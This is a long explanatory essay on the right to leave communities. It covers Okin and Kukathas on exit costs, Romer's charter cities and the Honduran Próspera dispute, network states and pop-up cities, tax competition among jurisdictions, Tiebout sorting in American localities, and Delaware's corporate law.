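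In Wisconsin v. Yoder, the state argued that children who later left the Amish would be unprepared for life outside. The Supreme Court called this speculative. It saw no evidence that people who left became a burden on society, and thought that Amish training in farming and practical work would serve them well. Justice Douglas dissented in part, because only one of the children had testified about what she wanted. He wrote that a child who hoped to become a pianist or an astronaut might need to break from the Amish tradition, and that her parents' decision to keep her out of high school could close off that future.

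Missing one or two years of high school may make little difference to someone who leaves at sixteen to work in construction, but it matters more to someone who wants to study medicine at thirty and has to begin with algebra. The ruling therefore added much more to the difficulty of leaving for some careers than for others. It also protected the Amish from a loss they could not easily have reversed, since fewer children may want to join a community that loses control of those years.

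### Okin's objection to Kukathas

In *Are There Any Cultural Rights?* (1992), Kukathas argued that a group's authority rests on its members' acquiescence, so if they are free to leave and choose to stay, outsiders have no general right to reform the group, however illiberal it is. In *The Liberal Archipelago*, he describes Fatima, a fisherman's wife in Malaysia who has never seriously considered another way of life or examined her own as a philosopher might. He thinks she still has the freedom that matters, because nobody forces her to act against her conscience.

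Under this view, a high cost may influence a person's decision to leave without making her less free to leave. An employer who doubles a worker's salary raises the cost of resigning, but few people would call this oppression. The argument is weaker when the group raises the cost by taking something away. A worker whose employer threatens to keep her savings if she resigns is still free to resign in Kukathas's sense. Whether *Hofer* resembles the higher salary or the confiscated savings depends on who had a claim to the colony's property.

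The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin criticized this reliance on exit in "Mistresses of Their Own Destiny" (2002). She argued that the people with most reason to leave a patriarchal group, often women and girls, are usually the least able to do so. Girls may receive less schooling than their brothers. They may marry early, to husbands chosen by their families, and have children before they can support themselves. They may also learn from childhood that a good woman is obedient, so they never seriously consider leaving and the right to leave gives them little protection.

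Okin also argued that unequal exit weakens the voice of women who stay. Men who can leave more easily can bargain for changes by threatening to go, while women whose threats are not credible have less influence over the group's rules. She questioned whether women should have to choose between staying and leaving at all, since a woman may love her religion, her language and her relatives while rejecting the rule that her husband decides everything. Anyone who tells her to leave is asking her to give up everything she loves there to be treated as an equal.

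Kukathas's reply rests on his fear of concentrated power. A state that tries to make everyone capable of leaving must judge how communities raise their children, and it may judge badly. Australian authorities took many Aboriginal children from their families in the twentieth century, often claiming to act for the children's welfare. Kukathas would rely on persuasion and on members who break away to bring about reform.

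This reply is strongest against a state that removes children or rewrites a religion. It is weaker against a rule that girls must learn to read, or a shelter that takes in a woman who has already decided to leave. Both require some public power, but far less than control over a whole way of life. Okin's argument is also limited, because some women stay out of devotion, and a policy that treats them as merely resigned to their lives would insult many who would reject its help.

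### Lowering the cost of leaving

An exit fund would give everyone who leaves a sum to start again. The kibbutz example shows why the size of that sum matters. Property there was worth 30 per member, an equal share was 110, and the high earners could get 100 outside. A payment of up to 10 would help those who left without giving the high earners a financial reason to go. A payment of 15 would raise their outside option to 115 and end equal sharing whether they left or stayed. If they left, the low earners would each receive 105, and if the kibbutz wanted to keep them, it would have to pay them 115 each and the others 105.

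A fund that covered a few months' rent and some training would therefore threaten a communal group much less than a right to a full share of the property. It would also do most for people with nothing, like the woman who could not get a loan. If the top layer paid for it from general taxes, the colony would not have to sell land, but other communities would bear part of the cost of the colony's rules. Their members, who keep their own savings, might reasonably ask why they should subsidise people who chose to give theirs up.

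Education makes leaving easier in several ways. In Alexander's compulsory lessons, children would learn that other communities exist, but they also need skills that are useful there. The top layer could require every child to learn a widely spoken language, arithmetic and enough science to continue at an outside school. Tests of these subjects would be less intrusive than a class on how to live. Even so, a common language gives children access to books and broadcasts that their community may have tried to exclude, and outside subjects take time away from scripture or farming. If such schooling leads half the young people to leave, a small community may die out even though nobody coerced it.

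Portable benefits are pensions, health insurance and qualifications that remain valid after a move. In the EU, someone who works for ten years in Spain and twenty in Germany can have the periods counted together to qualify for a pension, and each country pays its own part. The countries have to share records, but they don't need a single European pension. Portability does little for people whose community has no formal pensions. The Amish care for their own elderly as a religious duty, and Congress exempted many of them from Social Security in 1965. An Amish carpenter who leaves at fifty may have earned few rights to a public pension. Making him contribute to Social Security would protect him, but it would also replace part of the mutual dependence that his community believes God requires.

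These remedies can do little about the loss of a family. A global authority could stop parents from hiding a daughter's letters or could pay for visits, but it could not make them welcome her. Leaving with a brother or a group of friends would reduce this loss more than money could, but a fund that paid only individuals might not help people leave together.

### Exit without entry

A person who has the money, skills and courage to leave still needs somewhere to live. The 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone the right to leave any country and to return to their own. It also gives people the right to seek asylum from persecution, but no general right to enter another country.

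A right to exit alone would not have helped the passengers of the *St. Louis*, because the German government had let them go. The ship left Hamburg in May 1939 with more than 900 people, most of them Jews fleeing Nazi Germany, which was then pressing Jews to emigrate. Cuba refused to let most of them land, and the United States and Canada did not take them either. The ship returned to Europe, where Britain, France, Belgium and the Netherlands each took some of the passengers. More than 250 later died in the Holocaust, after Germany had overrun three of those countries.

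Some people may have nowhere to go even when there are many communities. Suppose there are twenty, and each turns down 80 per cent of applicants. If their decisions were unrelated, only about 1 per cent of applicants would be rejected by all twenty. But if they all rejected the same people, such as those who need expensive medical care, 80 per cent would have nowhere to go, however many communities there were. Most real communities would fall somewhere between these extremes.

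The communities best for a poor or sick person, such as a kibbutz that shares equally, may also be the most cautious about admitting her. Existing residents have other reasons to keep people out. Axios describes a report that gives zoning laws and "community gatekeeping" as major reasons for America's falling mobility, although no law stops Americans from moving between states.

The EU comes closer than most federations of nations to combining a right to leave one member country with a right to enter another. Its members must admit one another's citizens, but after three months, people who are not working may have to show that they have health insurance and enough money to avoid becoming a burden on public assistance. This protects each country's welfare system but excludes some of those who most need to move. A full right of entry would let them in, but it would make it much harder for communities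 such as kibbutzim to share equally among their members.

Kukathas accepted in 1992 that real freedom to leave a group depends on a wider society that is open to people who want to go, but his weak centre would have no power to create one. Alexander's capital, which must admit everyone, is one solution. Another would be to require every community to admit some newcomers or pay others to do so. If the payment rose with the cost of a person's care, even people who need expensive care could be welcome somewhere, but the top layer would have to assess each person's needs and set the payment. Even a guaranteed place may not suit the person who needs it. A devout woman who leaves her colony over its treatment of wives may find that no other community of her faith will take her, and she may hate the idea of living in a neutral city.

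### What if nobody leaves?

Alexander himself doubted that exit rights would change much. In an earlier piece, quoted in the essay that Slate Star Codex Abridged reproduces, he pointed out that Americans can get a passport cheaply and go to any country that will admit them, or choose among fifty states with different taxes, schools and gun laws. Yet he saw little political migration beyond the Free State Project, a small effort to gather libertarians in New Hampshire. People who went abroad usually did so for work or family. He concluded that property, friends, relatives and jobs keep people where they are, and that only very poor refugees and the very rich can really leave their countries.

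The migration figures support his claim about why people move more than his claim about how many do. A quarter of the Americans in the Census Bureau study changed states within fifteen years, and most of them were very likely neither refugees nor very rich. But according to Axios, those who move far usually do so for housing, work or a safer climate. *Why Partisans Do Not Sort* (2017), by the political scientists Jonathan Mummolo and Clayton Nall, found that Americans said they would like to live among people who shared their politics, but that affordable housing, good schools and low crime mattered more when they moved. Their moves did little to separate the parties.

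Moving costs help to explain this. Suppose someone values another state's policies at 1,000 dollars a year more than her own state's. At the median cost that Koşar and colleagues found, she would need 31 years to recoup the cost of moving. If she has to move anyway for a job, the same difference might lead her to pick one of two similar cities over the other. Respondents in that survey valued places whose social norms they found agreeable. Politics may therefore influence where people go more often than it makes them leave.

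Americans also have less to gain by moving to another state than the inhabitants of an archipelago might, because, as Alexander notes, the federal government limits how far state policies can differ. The gap between life inside and outside the kibbutz was much wider, and over a fifth of members left in twelve years, which they could do without changing country or language. Many seem to have left for better pay rather than because they had stopped believing in socialism, although equal pay, which cost able workers a lot of income, was also the kibbutz's central political principle.

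Oppression can produce far larger movements. Alexander mentions the Black Americans who left the South, about six million of them between 1910 and 1970. They were escaping segregation, the loss of the vote and racial violence, and looking for better wages. Many were not rich but had something to lose. Communities in an archipelago could differ as much as Mississippi and Chicago did in 1920, so their inhabitants might have stronger reasons to move than most Americans have today. They might also have to give up more, because a community with very different rules is likely to have a different language and faith, and no use for the skills they learned at home.

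## Founding new communities through charter cities and special zones

Even a person who can afford to leave and would be admitted elsewhere gains little by moving if every other community has the same rules as her own. A shortage of alternatives also lets rulers take more. In the earlier model, a ruler with 1,000 residents collected the most by taking 5 from each, because they could get the same services elsewhere without paying any take. Suppose instead that the only other community has a ruler who also takes 5. Nobody gains by moving there, so the first ruler keeps all his residents and collects 5,000. If he raises his take to 7.5, only the 250 people with exit costs below 2.5 leave, and he collects 5,625. If someone then founds a third community that takes nothing, the first ruler's best take falls back to 5 and his revenue to 2,500.

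Existing communities may be slow to offer anything new. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has funded and visited several attempts to start communities from scratch. In *Let a thousand societies bloom*, Buterin (2025) observes that changing an established city's laws is hard because many people have a stake in them. A homeowner who chose a street for its ban on tall buildings will defend the ban. A new city has no such residents yet, but its founders need land. Alexander's UniGov would give them a ship and an empty island, but almost all real land belongs to a state, so real founders have to persuade a government to give up some of its control.

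### Romer's charter city

Paul Romer proposed charter cities in 2009. Under his plan, a government sets aside empty land, large enough for a city of perhaps millions, so that no existing residents have to accept new rules. It adopts a charter that sets the city's rules on property, policing, courts and trade. People who like these rules move in, and they can leave if they change their minds. A foreign government with a good record guarantees the charter, for instance by supplying judges or police. Romer's model was Hong Kong, where British rule gave Chinese migrants an alternative to the mainland. Britain had taken Hong Kong by force, but Romer wanted the host country to invite the guarantor.

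The guarantor is there to make the host's promises believable. Suppose a firm can build a power station for 100 million that will earn 10 million a year, so it needs ten years to get its money back. A government that wants the station will promise low taxes, but once the firm has built something it cannot move, the next government gains by raising them. If the firm expects this, it may never build. A guarantor that the host cannot overrule removes the danger, but it also puts foreign officials in charge of people who did not elect them. Critics called this colonialism, and Romer answered that everyone in the city would have chosen to come.

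Shenzhen, on the border with Hong Kong, is the usual example of what new rules can achieve. China made it a special economic zone in 1980, and it grew from a small town and its surrounding villages into a city of more than 17 million. Firms there could accept foreign investment and hire workers on contract when most of China could not. But Shenzhen had no guarantor and no charter that bound Beijing. The national government kept control of the courts and police, and it could have closed the zone. Investors relied on the leadership wanting the zone to succeed, which suggests that a zone can do without a guarantor as long as its host wants it to prosper. Shenzhen also offered a narrower choice than Romer had in mind. Workers could earn more there, but they still lived under one-party rule, and those without local household registration had limited access to schools and health care.

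### Two laws in Honduras

Honduras has had special economic regimes for more than fifty years, and these older regimes have caused no controversy, according to the newspaper La Prensa's *El futuro de las Zedes sigue pendiente de una solución legal*. In 2011 the Honduran Congress went further and passed a law for special development regions based on Romer's idea. Romer expected to help oversee them, but he withdrew in September 2012 after the government signed an agreement with investors without showing it to him. A month later the Supreme Court struck the law down by 13 votes to 2, ruling that it gave away national territory and sovereignty. In December, Congress dismissed four of the five judges in the court's constitutional chamber. All four had voted against the regions, but the official reason was a ruling on police reform.

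Congress then amended three articles of the constitution and in 2013 passed a second law, which created employment and economic development zones, known by their Spanish initials as ZEDEs. Each could have its own regulations, taxes and courts. No foreign government guaranteed them. The law required a committee to supervise them, and the Honduran president chose its first members.

The best-known zone, Próspera, is on the Caribbean island of Roatán. *Próspera* (2026), a report in the Chilean newspaper El Mostrador, describes it as financed by Silicon Valley magnates and linked to the investor Peter Thiel. Buterin's *Network sovereignties are at least four different concepts in one category* explains that businesses there can often choose to follow the regulations of a major foreign country, and some can avoid regulation altogether if they buy liability insurance. A clinic that wanted to sell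 an unapproved treatment would have to find an insurer willing to compensate any patients the treatment harmed. The insurer would have a reason to demand precautions, but not pointless ones, because it would lose the clinic to a competitor if it did. But in 2025 Próspera had only one insurer, which the zone itself ran, so nobody had yet tested whether competition would discourage pointless demands.

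When Buterin visited, Próspera had about 100 residents, and the place where he stayed had one restaurant and no other amenities within walking distance. Erick Brimen, the chief executive of the company behind the zone, told La Prensa that the zone had about 600 firms and around 3,500 jobs at its peak. These figures could fit with a tiny population, because firms can register in Próspera without their owners or staff living there. However, they come from a company seeking compensation for lost business.

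### From repeal to arbitration

The zones became a major issue in the 2021 election. The winner, Xiomara Castro, had promised to abolish them, and Congress repealed the law in 2022. That December the company behind Próspera announced a claim against Honduras under a trade agreement between the United States, Central America and the Dominican Republic. It brought the claim at ICSID, the World Bank's centre for disputes between investors and states. According to El Periódico Honduras' *ZEDE Prospera presenta demanda millonaria contra el Estado de Honduras* (2022), the company estimated that it would lose up to $10.775 billion if its whole investment failed. That was roughly a third of the country's annual economic output. The company also asked Honduras to respect a promise of fifty years of legal stability.

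The company later reduced the claim to $1.63 billion. The Honduran attorney general's office called the cut a sign that the state's defence was sound, but Revista E&N's *Próspera ZEDE redujo 85 % el monto reclamado en arbitraje contra Honduras* notes that the office did not explain the company's reasons. The original figure still appears in press reports.

In September 2024 the Supreme Court declared the zones unconstitutional. El Heraldo's *La PGR espera que Próspera busque conciliación con el Estado de Honduras* reports that the judges were unanimous on that point and that their ruling covered both the 2013 law and the constitutional amendment behind it. They voted 8 to 7 to treat the zones as void from the beginning, so in Honduran law it was as if the zones had never had a legal basis.

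In late 2026 the dispute remained unresolved. Firms in the zones continued to operate, but without the legal regime that had attracted them. Nasry Asfura, who became president in January, belongs to the party that created the zones, and investors expected him to be friendlier. But on 21 September the attorney general's office filed a criminal complaint against two people linked to Próspera, accusing them of treason and usurping public functions. The next day the company proposed talks, as El Heraldo's *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR* reports. It said that it was not a party to the complaint and promised to attract more than $1 billion in investment if the government let it operate. The attorney general was willing to listen but said that he had to enforce the court's ruling. *Próspera Under Attack*, an article in the pro-investor newsletter Stone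 Cold Truth, says, however, that an official in his office had already rejected an offer of talks in March.

### Investors, voters and neighbours

Próspera's investors argue that they relied on a law that Honduras had passed. Brimen told La Prensa that the law promised a transition of at least ten years if the zones ended, and that treaties protected existing investments for fifty years. He also cites the constitution's ban on retroactive laws. People who moved to the zone or opened a clinic there have a similar complaint, since they planned their lives and businesses around rules that the state withdrew.

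Juan Carlos Barrientos, a Honduran constitutional lawyer, replies that the ban on retroactivity concerns punishments such as prison and fines, and that the Supreme Court may annul an unconstitutional law from its origin. He points out that nobody has expropriated the firms, which could continue under ordinary Honduran law. That option is less useful to a firm that came to Roatán to do something ordinary law does not allow. Barrientos accepts that the investors have grounds for arbitration, because the law was in force when they invested, but says they must prove how much they lost.

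The government's strongest argument concerns consent. Hondurans had elected the Congress that created the zones, but the courts rejected its first law, and it passed the second only after removing some of the judges who had ruled against the first. Voters later chose a president who promised repeal. If the fifty-year guarantee had held, people not yet born in 2013 could not have changed the decision for much of their lives. Voters had reason to resent that guarantee, but it also made the charter useful to investors, because a promise that every new government could cancel would have given little assurance to anyone deciding whether to build a power station.

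Próspera's neighbours had even less say. The zone borders Crawfish Rock, a small village whose residents feared losing their land because the 2013 law allowed the state to expropriate property for the zones. Buterin reports that Próspera has internal rules against expropriating anyone and voluntarily pays 12 per cent of its tax revenue to the Honduran government. But Próspera could revoke those rules, so a villager who relied on them would be in much the same position as the investors who relied on the state. Opposition also continues beyond Roatán. In October 2026, *Honduras*, an article in the left-wing campaigning outlet Tercera Información, described popular movements mobilising against what they saw as a surrender of national sovereignty.

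### A charter with no one above it

Honduras could withdraw Próspera's charter because no higher authority had guaranteed it. The arbitration tribunal is the nearest substitute, but it is slow and its main power is to order a payment. Javier Briceño, an arbitration specialist, expects a decision in 2028, six years after the repeal. He says the company chiefly wants to keep operating. He may not be impartial, since Stone Cold Truth says a lawyer of the same name delivered the March offer of talks. Honduras also left the arbitration convention in August 2024 and rejoined two years later, according to El Heraldo's *Honduras regresa al Ciadi el 16 de agosto*. Pending cases continued in the meantime, but states are only partly subject to the system because they can leave it.

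A global top layer could fill this gap. It could register a charter and order the host to stop if it tried to cancel the charter early. It would have to decide which charters were valid, including whether a Congress that had just dismissed four judges could bind the country for fifty years. Always upholding charters would let a corrupt government sell territory that its successors would never recover, while always deferring to the host would leave founders no safer than they were in Honduras. Buterin suggests a compromise that would stop a host from abolishing a zone suddenly but let each new government moderately adjust some of the zone's privileges. A new government might, for example, raise the zone's payment from 12 per cent to 15 without closing it.

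Some founders have tried to do without a host country. *No Mods, No Masters* (Sobel and Grimmelmann 2025), a draft paper by two law professors, describes a libertarian's attempt around 1970 to build a Republic of Minerva on a reef in the South Pacific. Its government would have sold services instead of levying taxes. Tonga claimed the reef and seized it by force. In 2017 the Seasteading Institute, which promotes floating communities, signed an agreement with French Polynesia to develop a pilot project. Local fishermen feared losing access to a lagoon that fed them, nearly 1,750 people signed a petition, and the agreement lapsed. The empty land that Romer proposes to build on is hard to find, partly because a place can look empty to founders when other people depend on it. A global authority that handed out unclaimed territory would first have to hear from people like these fishermen.

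### Network states and pop-up cities

The investor Balaji Srinivasan proposes forming a community before acquiring land. His network state begins online, with a founder and a shared moral purpose. Its members then raise money for properties around the world, link them through the internet, and publish a count of their people, income and land. They hope existing states will grant diplomatic recognition once these numbers are large enough. Srinivasan calls this "100% democracy" because every member has chosen to join, whereas in an ordinary democracy 51 per cent can impose their will on the rest. Members do choose to join, but they may later disagree about matters such as schools, and their children will not have made that choice.

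Buterin tested part of the idea in 2023 with Zuzalu, a "popup city" in Montenegro. In an interview for the Charter Cities Institute, he called it a "crazy social experiment" that brought about 200 people to live together for two months. They came mainly from groups interested in Ethereum, artificial intelligence and longer lifespans. Several hundred others visited for a week or two. Buterin thinks the size and length worked well. The group was large enough for smaller ones to form around cooking, exercise or research. He says two months is also long enough for the stay to become ordinary life, rather than a break from it as a week would be.

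Buterin's assessment of what followed is more sober. Zuzalu inspired other temporary settlements, and he has heard that Edge City, one of the organisers, now covers its costs. But short rentals are expensive, and a settlement that lasts 40 days can change little about its surroundings beyond adding paper and cardboard decorations. Organisers found it hard to involve local people except as suppliers. Over time the gatherings became shorter, smaller and more alike, and he worries that they will end up as conferences. He repeated this concern on Green Pill's podcast *Let a Thousand Societies Bloom with Vitalik Buterin* (2026). His criticisms carry more weight than his praise because he started the movement and still supports it.

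Two of the original ambitions also faded. Few of the pop-up settlements sought legal autonomy, because 30 days is too short to benefit from new laws. Few tried new forms of government, because anyone unhappy with the organisers could start a rival event. Vitalia, one of Zuzalu's successors, split this way. So pop-ups have brought like-minded people together but given them almost no choice of laws, and have put little pressure on existing governments.

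Buterin now favours permanent settlements. He thinks 100 people are probably too few, but gives Longyearbyen, in the Norwegian Arctic, as an example of a viable small town. Its 2,600 people support about ten restaurants, a school, a hospital and an airport. Specialised towns can manage at this size, but a general-purpose city needs far more people to compete with established cities. A group could start with a conditional promise, in which each person lists acceptable destinations and agrees to move if enough others do. This would have helped the dissatisfied residents of Ashby, who gained nothing by moving to Barton alone.

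### Why bureaucracy returns

People who start a new community to escape officials may have to appoint their own. Sobel and Grimmelmann argue that any community will have disputes, and that a group whose members all know each other can settle them informally. As the group grows, it has to deal with many similar cases between strangers, so it needs a bureaucracy, with written rules, people whose job is to apply them, and records that keep decisions consistent. They compare this to the way unrelated crustaceans have repeatedly evolved into crabs.

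One example is The DAO, an investment fund launched on Ethereum in 2016. Its software was supposed to carry out investors' votes without managers. Someone found a bug and used it to divert tens of millions of dollars. The software had permitted the transfer, so on one view nothing was wrong, but many of the people involved called it theft. Ethereum's leading developers met to decide what to do, and the network eventually split into one version that reversed the transfer and another that let it stand. Another example is Wikipedia, which began with few rules and now has an elaborate hierarchy of editors and procedures.

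These cases are better evidence that politics returns than that bureaucracy always does. The dispute over The DAO ended in a split, which is a form of exit, and Minerva failed before it had enough people to need a bureaucracy. Sobel and Grimmelmann call bureaucracy common rather than inevitable, and they have not yet written the part of their draft that would compare these projects with the history of English courts. But Buterin's account of the pop-ups fits their argument. A permanent town could not neglect government the way the pop-ups' organisers did when everyone was going home in a month. A new community can still offer different rules from its neighbours, even if it needs as many officials to apply them.

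### Who gets in and who is in charge

New communities have mostly served people who already had choices. Minerva would have admitted only those who could support themselves, and its founder intended to turn away "collectivists" and anarchists. Buterin's earlier essay distinguishes projects for entrepreneurs, for families who want cheaper towns, for people who work remotely, and for exiles. Exiles have the most pressing reason to move, and they first need permission to enter a country. Buterin therefore suggests group visas, under which a government would vet a community once and then admit the 100 to 1,000 people on its list.

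This could help a programmer from a poor country whose passport gets her into few other countries. But if her visa depended on her membership, she could not leave the community without leaving the country, and the community's leaders could have her deported by removing her from the membership list. A global authority that wanted to protect the right to leave would have to let her stay for a while, or require the host country to consider her on her own merits.

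Investors usually arrive before residents, and the two groups may want different things. Suppose a company rents plots for 1,000 a year, and a dentist spends 50,000 fitting out a surgery that she cannot take with her. The company had to offer good terms to attract her, but it can now raise the rent well above 1,000 before she would leave. It may hold back because other dentists would hear of it, but it has less reason to do so once the plots are full or the investors want their money back. Residents could have votes, but then investors would have to trust them not to tax away the profits, just as they once had to trust the host government.

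Romer, whose enthusiasm for charter cities later waned, came to suspect that some people who say they want to be rid of government really want "a new government in which I get to be dictator". In Honduras, the company and its affiliates brought the arbitration claim, so any compensation will go to them. Residents who moved to Roatán for the zone's rules but own no part of the company would have no claim to a share.

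## Whether competition keeps communities different

A new community widens people's choice only if it offers something the others do not, and goes on offering it. Free movement makes communities more different when people who share an unusual taste gather in one place and vote for it, but more alike when communities compete for the same people or investment. Suppose a religious order founds a town that bans business on holy days. The ban draws believers from elsewhere, and the town becomes more distinctive. But if the town also needs a factory to pay for its schools, and the factory runs all week, then it and every other town that wants the factory have a reason to allow business on holy days.

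### Measuring variety

A simple measure of variety between communities is the effective number of types. Ecologists use the same formula for species and economists use it for competing firms. It divides one by the sum of the squared population shares:

effective number of types = 1 / (*p*₁² + *p*₂² + … + *p*ₙ²)

Suppose communities are religious, socialist, libertarian or technocratic, and a quarter of the population lives in each type. The squared shares add up to 0.25, so the effective number of types is 4. If people then move until 70 per cent live in technocratic communities and 10 per cent in each of the other types, the squares add up to 0.52 and the effective number falls to 1.9. When the residents of Ashby and Barton sorted themselves, the effective number of policies rose from 1 to almost exactly 2.

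The measure describes how people live, which can differ from the options they have. Someone who wants to join a socialist community can still find one after the shift to technocracy. The result also depends on how an observer defines the types. The formula does not account for how different the types are, so two similar kinds of socialism count as much as socialism and theocracy.

### Why communities tax capital too lightly

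Economists have studied rivalry most closely in the taxation of capital, such as factories and machines. In *Pigou, Tiebout, Property Taxation, and the Underprovision of Local Public Goods*, Zodrow and Mieszkowski (1986) imagined a country of identical communities, each with a fixed amount of land. Capital moves freely between them, but the country's total stock is fixed. Every local government wants what is best for its residents and would prefer to charge each of them a fixed sum, or head tax, which drives no capital away. The model limits the head tax, so the government has to tax capital as well.

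Suppose a town has 10,000 machines and taxes each at 10. Raising the tax by 0.10 would bring in another 1,000 if no machines moved, but 20 leave, which reduces revenue by 200, so the town gains about 800. The owners of the remaining machines must still earn what they could earn elsewhere, so the tax falls on the town's landowners, who lose about 1,000. Each extra unit of services therefore costs residents 1.25, and the town stops raising the tax once an extra unit is worth less than that to them.

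For the country as a whole, an extra unit of services costs only 1, because the 200 in tax on the 20 machines goes to other towns. If every town raised its tax by 0.10 at the same time, there would be no gain from moving a machine, so all of them would stay. But each town decides alone and fears losing capital, so no town provides services worth between 1 and 1.25 per unit of cost.

In general, a community stops adding services when one more unit is worth 1/(1 − *T*φ/*K*) units of private spending. Here *T* is the tax on each machine, *K* is the number of machines, and φ is the number of machines that would leave if the tax rose by 1.

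The formula suggests that competition can make towns more alike, although identical towns cannot show whether it does. A town that taxes its machines at 10 pays 1.25 for each extra unit of services, while a town with as many equally mobile machines, taxed at only 2, pays about 1.04. The pressure is greatest on the communities that want the most generous services, which narrows the range between them. *Tax and the City* makes a similar prediction about size. In its model, large jurisdictions cut their capital taxes more than small ones as competition between regions grows, and may eventually tax capital less than small ones do.

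*A theory of interregional tax competition* (Wilson, 1986) also models governments that hold down taxes and spending to attract capital. Wilson showed that this competition need not occur in theory, but argued that it must under realistic conditions. He found another kind of waste, in which communities use more capital to produce a given service than they would if they minimised costs at the prices private firms face.

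These results conflict with Tiebout's optimism because they assume different taxes. In the Tiebout models described in Wilson's *Theories of Tax Competition*, each resident or firm pays exactly what it costs the community to serve it, so a community gains nothing from one more factory and has no reason to compete for it. When capital is taxed at more than the cost of serving it, each factory brings a surplus, and communities compete for it. Calabrese, Epple and Romano (2011), in *Inefficiencies from Metropolitan Political and Fiscal Decentralization*, likewise found that local governments could be efficient with head taxes but were highly inefficient with property taxes. But a head tax takes as much from a cleaner as from a surgeon, so many communities would reject it.

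The top layer could set a minimum tax or provide the services itself. A minimum tax would protect generous communities but prohibit a community whose members wanted hardly any taxes or services. For central provision, *Optimal Fiscal Federalism in the Presence of Tax Competition* (Janeba and Wilson, 2010) assumes that the smallest coalition able to win a vote in the central legislature decides what the legislature provides. Regions outside that coalition may then get little of what they need.

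### Discovery and the race to the bottom

In a 1968 lecture, Hayek called competition a discovery procedure. He meant that nobody knows beforehand which products or methods will work best, and people find out through competition. This is also a reason to let communities try different laws, even if some fail. In 1977, for example, Wyoming created the limited liability company, which protects its owners from the company's debts, as a corporation does, but is taxed like a partnership. Other states copied it, slowly at first, and by the late 1990s all of them allowed such companies.

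This kind of discovery requires communities to differ at first, but it makes them more alike as they copy what works. At first no American state let businesses form LLCs, then some did, and now all do. Few people would regret that. But imitation can also spread a policy whose benefits appear sooner than its harms. A town that stops maintaining its sewers can cut taxes and attract residents for years before the pipes fail.

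Rivalry might also lead to a race to the bottom, in which communities keep cutting taxes or standards to undercut one another. The average statutory tax rate on company profits in OECD countries, most of them rich, fell from about 32 per cent in 2000 to about 24 per cent two decades later. Competition may explain the fall, but countries could also have cut their rates for similar domestic reasons. The rates did not converge completely, as Hungary taxed profits at 9 per cent and Germany at about 30. Firms that depend on skilled workers and good roads may accept a higher tax to get them, which lets some places specialise in public services and others in low taxes.

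American states provide a closer test. In *Tax competition among U.S. States*, Chirinko and Wilson (2011) asked whether states were "racing to the bottom" or "riding on a seesaw". In a race, a state cuts its tax on capital when other states cut theirs, while on a seesaw it raises its own. They found a seesaw once they allowed for delayed reactions and for national events that affected states differently, and concluded that taxes on capital had fallen mainly because states were responding to the same events. Many earlier studies had found that states followed one another, so the result depends heavily on how researchers separate imitation from common causes.

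### American localities from 1850 to 1990

If sorting were the stronger force, American localities should have become more different from one another as moving became cheaper. *Assessing the Importance of Tiebout Sorting* (Rhode and Strumpf 2003) derives this prediction from a version of Tiebout's model in which people care only about local services but face a cost to move. When that cost falls, differences between communities in what residents want either grow or stay the same.

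Moving became easier. In 1998 prices, driving a mile cost about $1.44 in 1903 and 55 cents in the 1990s. It also became cheaper for migrants to keep in touch with home. A three-minute call from New York to San Francisco cost $314 in 1915 and less than a dollar in 1995.

Rhode and Strumpf compared municipalities in a random tenth of American counties, the 92 municipalities of greater Boston, and all counties outside Alaska. They measured differences in taxes and spending by the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the average. The coefficient for education spending per person across counties fell from 0.66 in 1890 to 0.25 in 1992. Across the sampled municipalities, the coefficient for school taxes fell by two-thirds between 1880 and 1992.

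Censuses don't record which public services people want, so Rhode and Strumpf used characteristics that tend to go with political views, including race, age, religion, home ownership and presidential vote. They measured separation with a dissimilarity index, which is 0 if every place has the same mix of people and 1 if the groups live entirely apart. The index for presidential votes across counties fell from 0.27 in 1892 to 0.17 in 1988. The index for the Black share of the population across municipalities fell from 0.72 in 1870 to 0.57 in 1990.

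Some differences between communities grew. Black residents of greater Boston became more concentrated in certain municipalities, which Rhode and Strumpf attributed mainly to racial discrimination, and some differences in taxes increased slightly after the 1960s or 1970s. But most of the evidence pointed to convergence, and differences shrank most in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, when transport and communication seem to have improved fastest.

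People's reasons for moving help explain this. In a large national housing survey, only 5 per cent of recent movers gave public services as their main reason, while about half gave work, family or friends. Someone who moves for a job may settle among people with different politics. Metropolitan areas each became more mixed as they became more like one another. Between 1930 and 1990, the average sum of squared racial shares within them, a measure of racial concentration, fell by over 10 per cent.

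Competition may also have made communities more alike. Rhode and Strumpf suggested that communities competing for the same desirable residents, such as the rich, adopt similar policies, which gives people less reason to sort. They considered this more promising than a zoning explanation but did not test it. State and federal governments also took over more services, though Rhode and Strumpf argued that this could slow sorting but not reverse it. Their study is therefore strong evidence that localities became more alike, but much weaker evidence that competition was the cause.

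It also doesn't show that sorting stopped. The characteristics are imperfect guides to what people want, and the places may be too large to reveal it. In 1980, nearly half of the racial differences between neighbourhoods lay within municipalities, where residents share a local government. In the simulations in *Tiebout Sorting and Neighborhood Stratification*, the extra sorting from cheaper commuting was between neighbourhoods, and was stronger by race and education than by income. So people could have become more sorted by neighbourhood while their towns became more alike. The data also end around 1990, and counties have since moved further apart in presidential voting.

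### Companies that can leave by paperwork

American companies can easily leave one state's corporate law for another's. A company with factories in Ohio and customers in California can make Delaware its legal home by filing documents, if its board and shareholders approve. Delaware law then governs disputes between its directors and shareholders, while its workers and buildings stay where they are.

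In 1974 the law professor William Cary called the result a race for the bottom. Managers usually propose where a company incorporates, so a state that wants incorporation fees has a reason to favour managers over shareholders. Cary wanted federal minimum standards. Another law professor, Roberta Romano, replied in *The Genius of American Corporate Law* (1993) that investors pay less for shares in a company governed by bad law. Managers who need to raise money, or who fear a takeover if the share price drops, therefore have a reason to choose good law.

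Romano's side cited studies that found higher shareholder wealth in companies incorporated in Delaware. Bebchuk, Cohen and Ferrell showed in *Does the Evidence Favor State Competition in Corporate Law?* that this correlation was not robust and did not establish that Delaware law caused it. Kahan (2014) notes in *The State of State Competition for Incorporations* that other scholars think the competition barely exists. Kahan and Kamar (2002) argued in *The Myth of State Competition in Corporate Law* that no state except Delaware could gain meaningful tax revenue or legal business by attracting companies, so few had tried.

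Population size helps explain this. According to the Delaware Division of Corporations' *Annual Report Statistics*, the business brought in $2.05 billion in the 2025 fiscal year. That is about $2,000 for each of Delaware's roughly one million residents, but it would be only about $65 for each resident of Texas.

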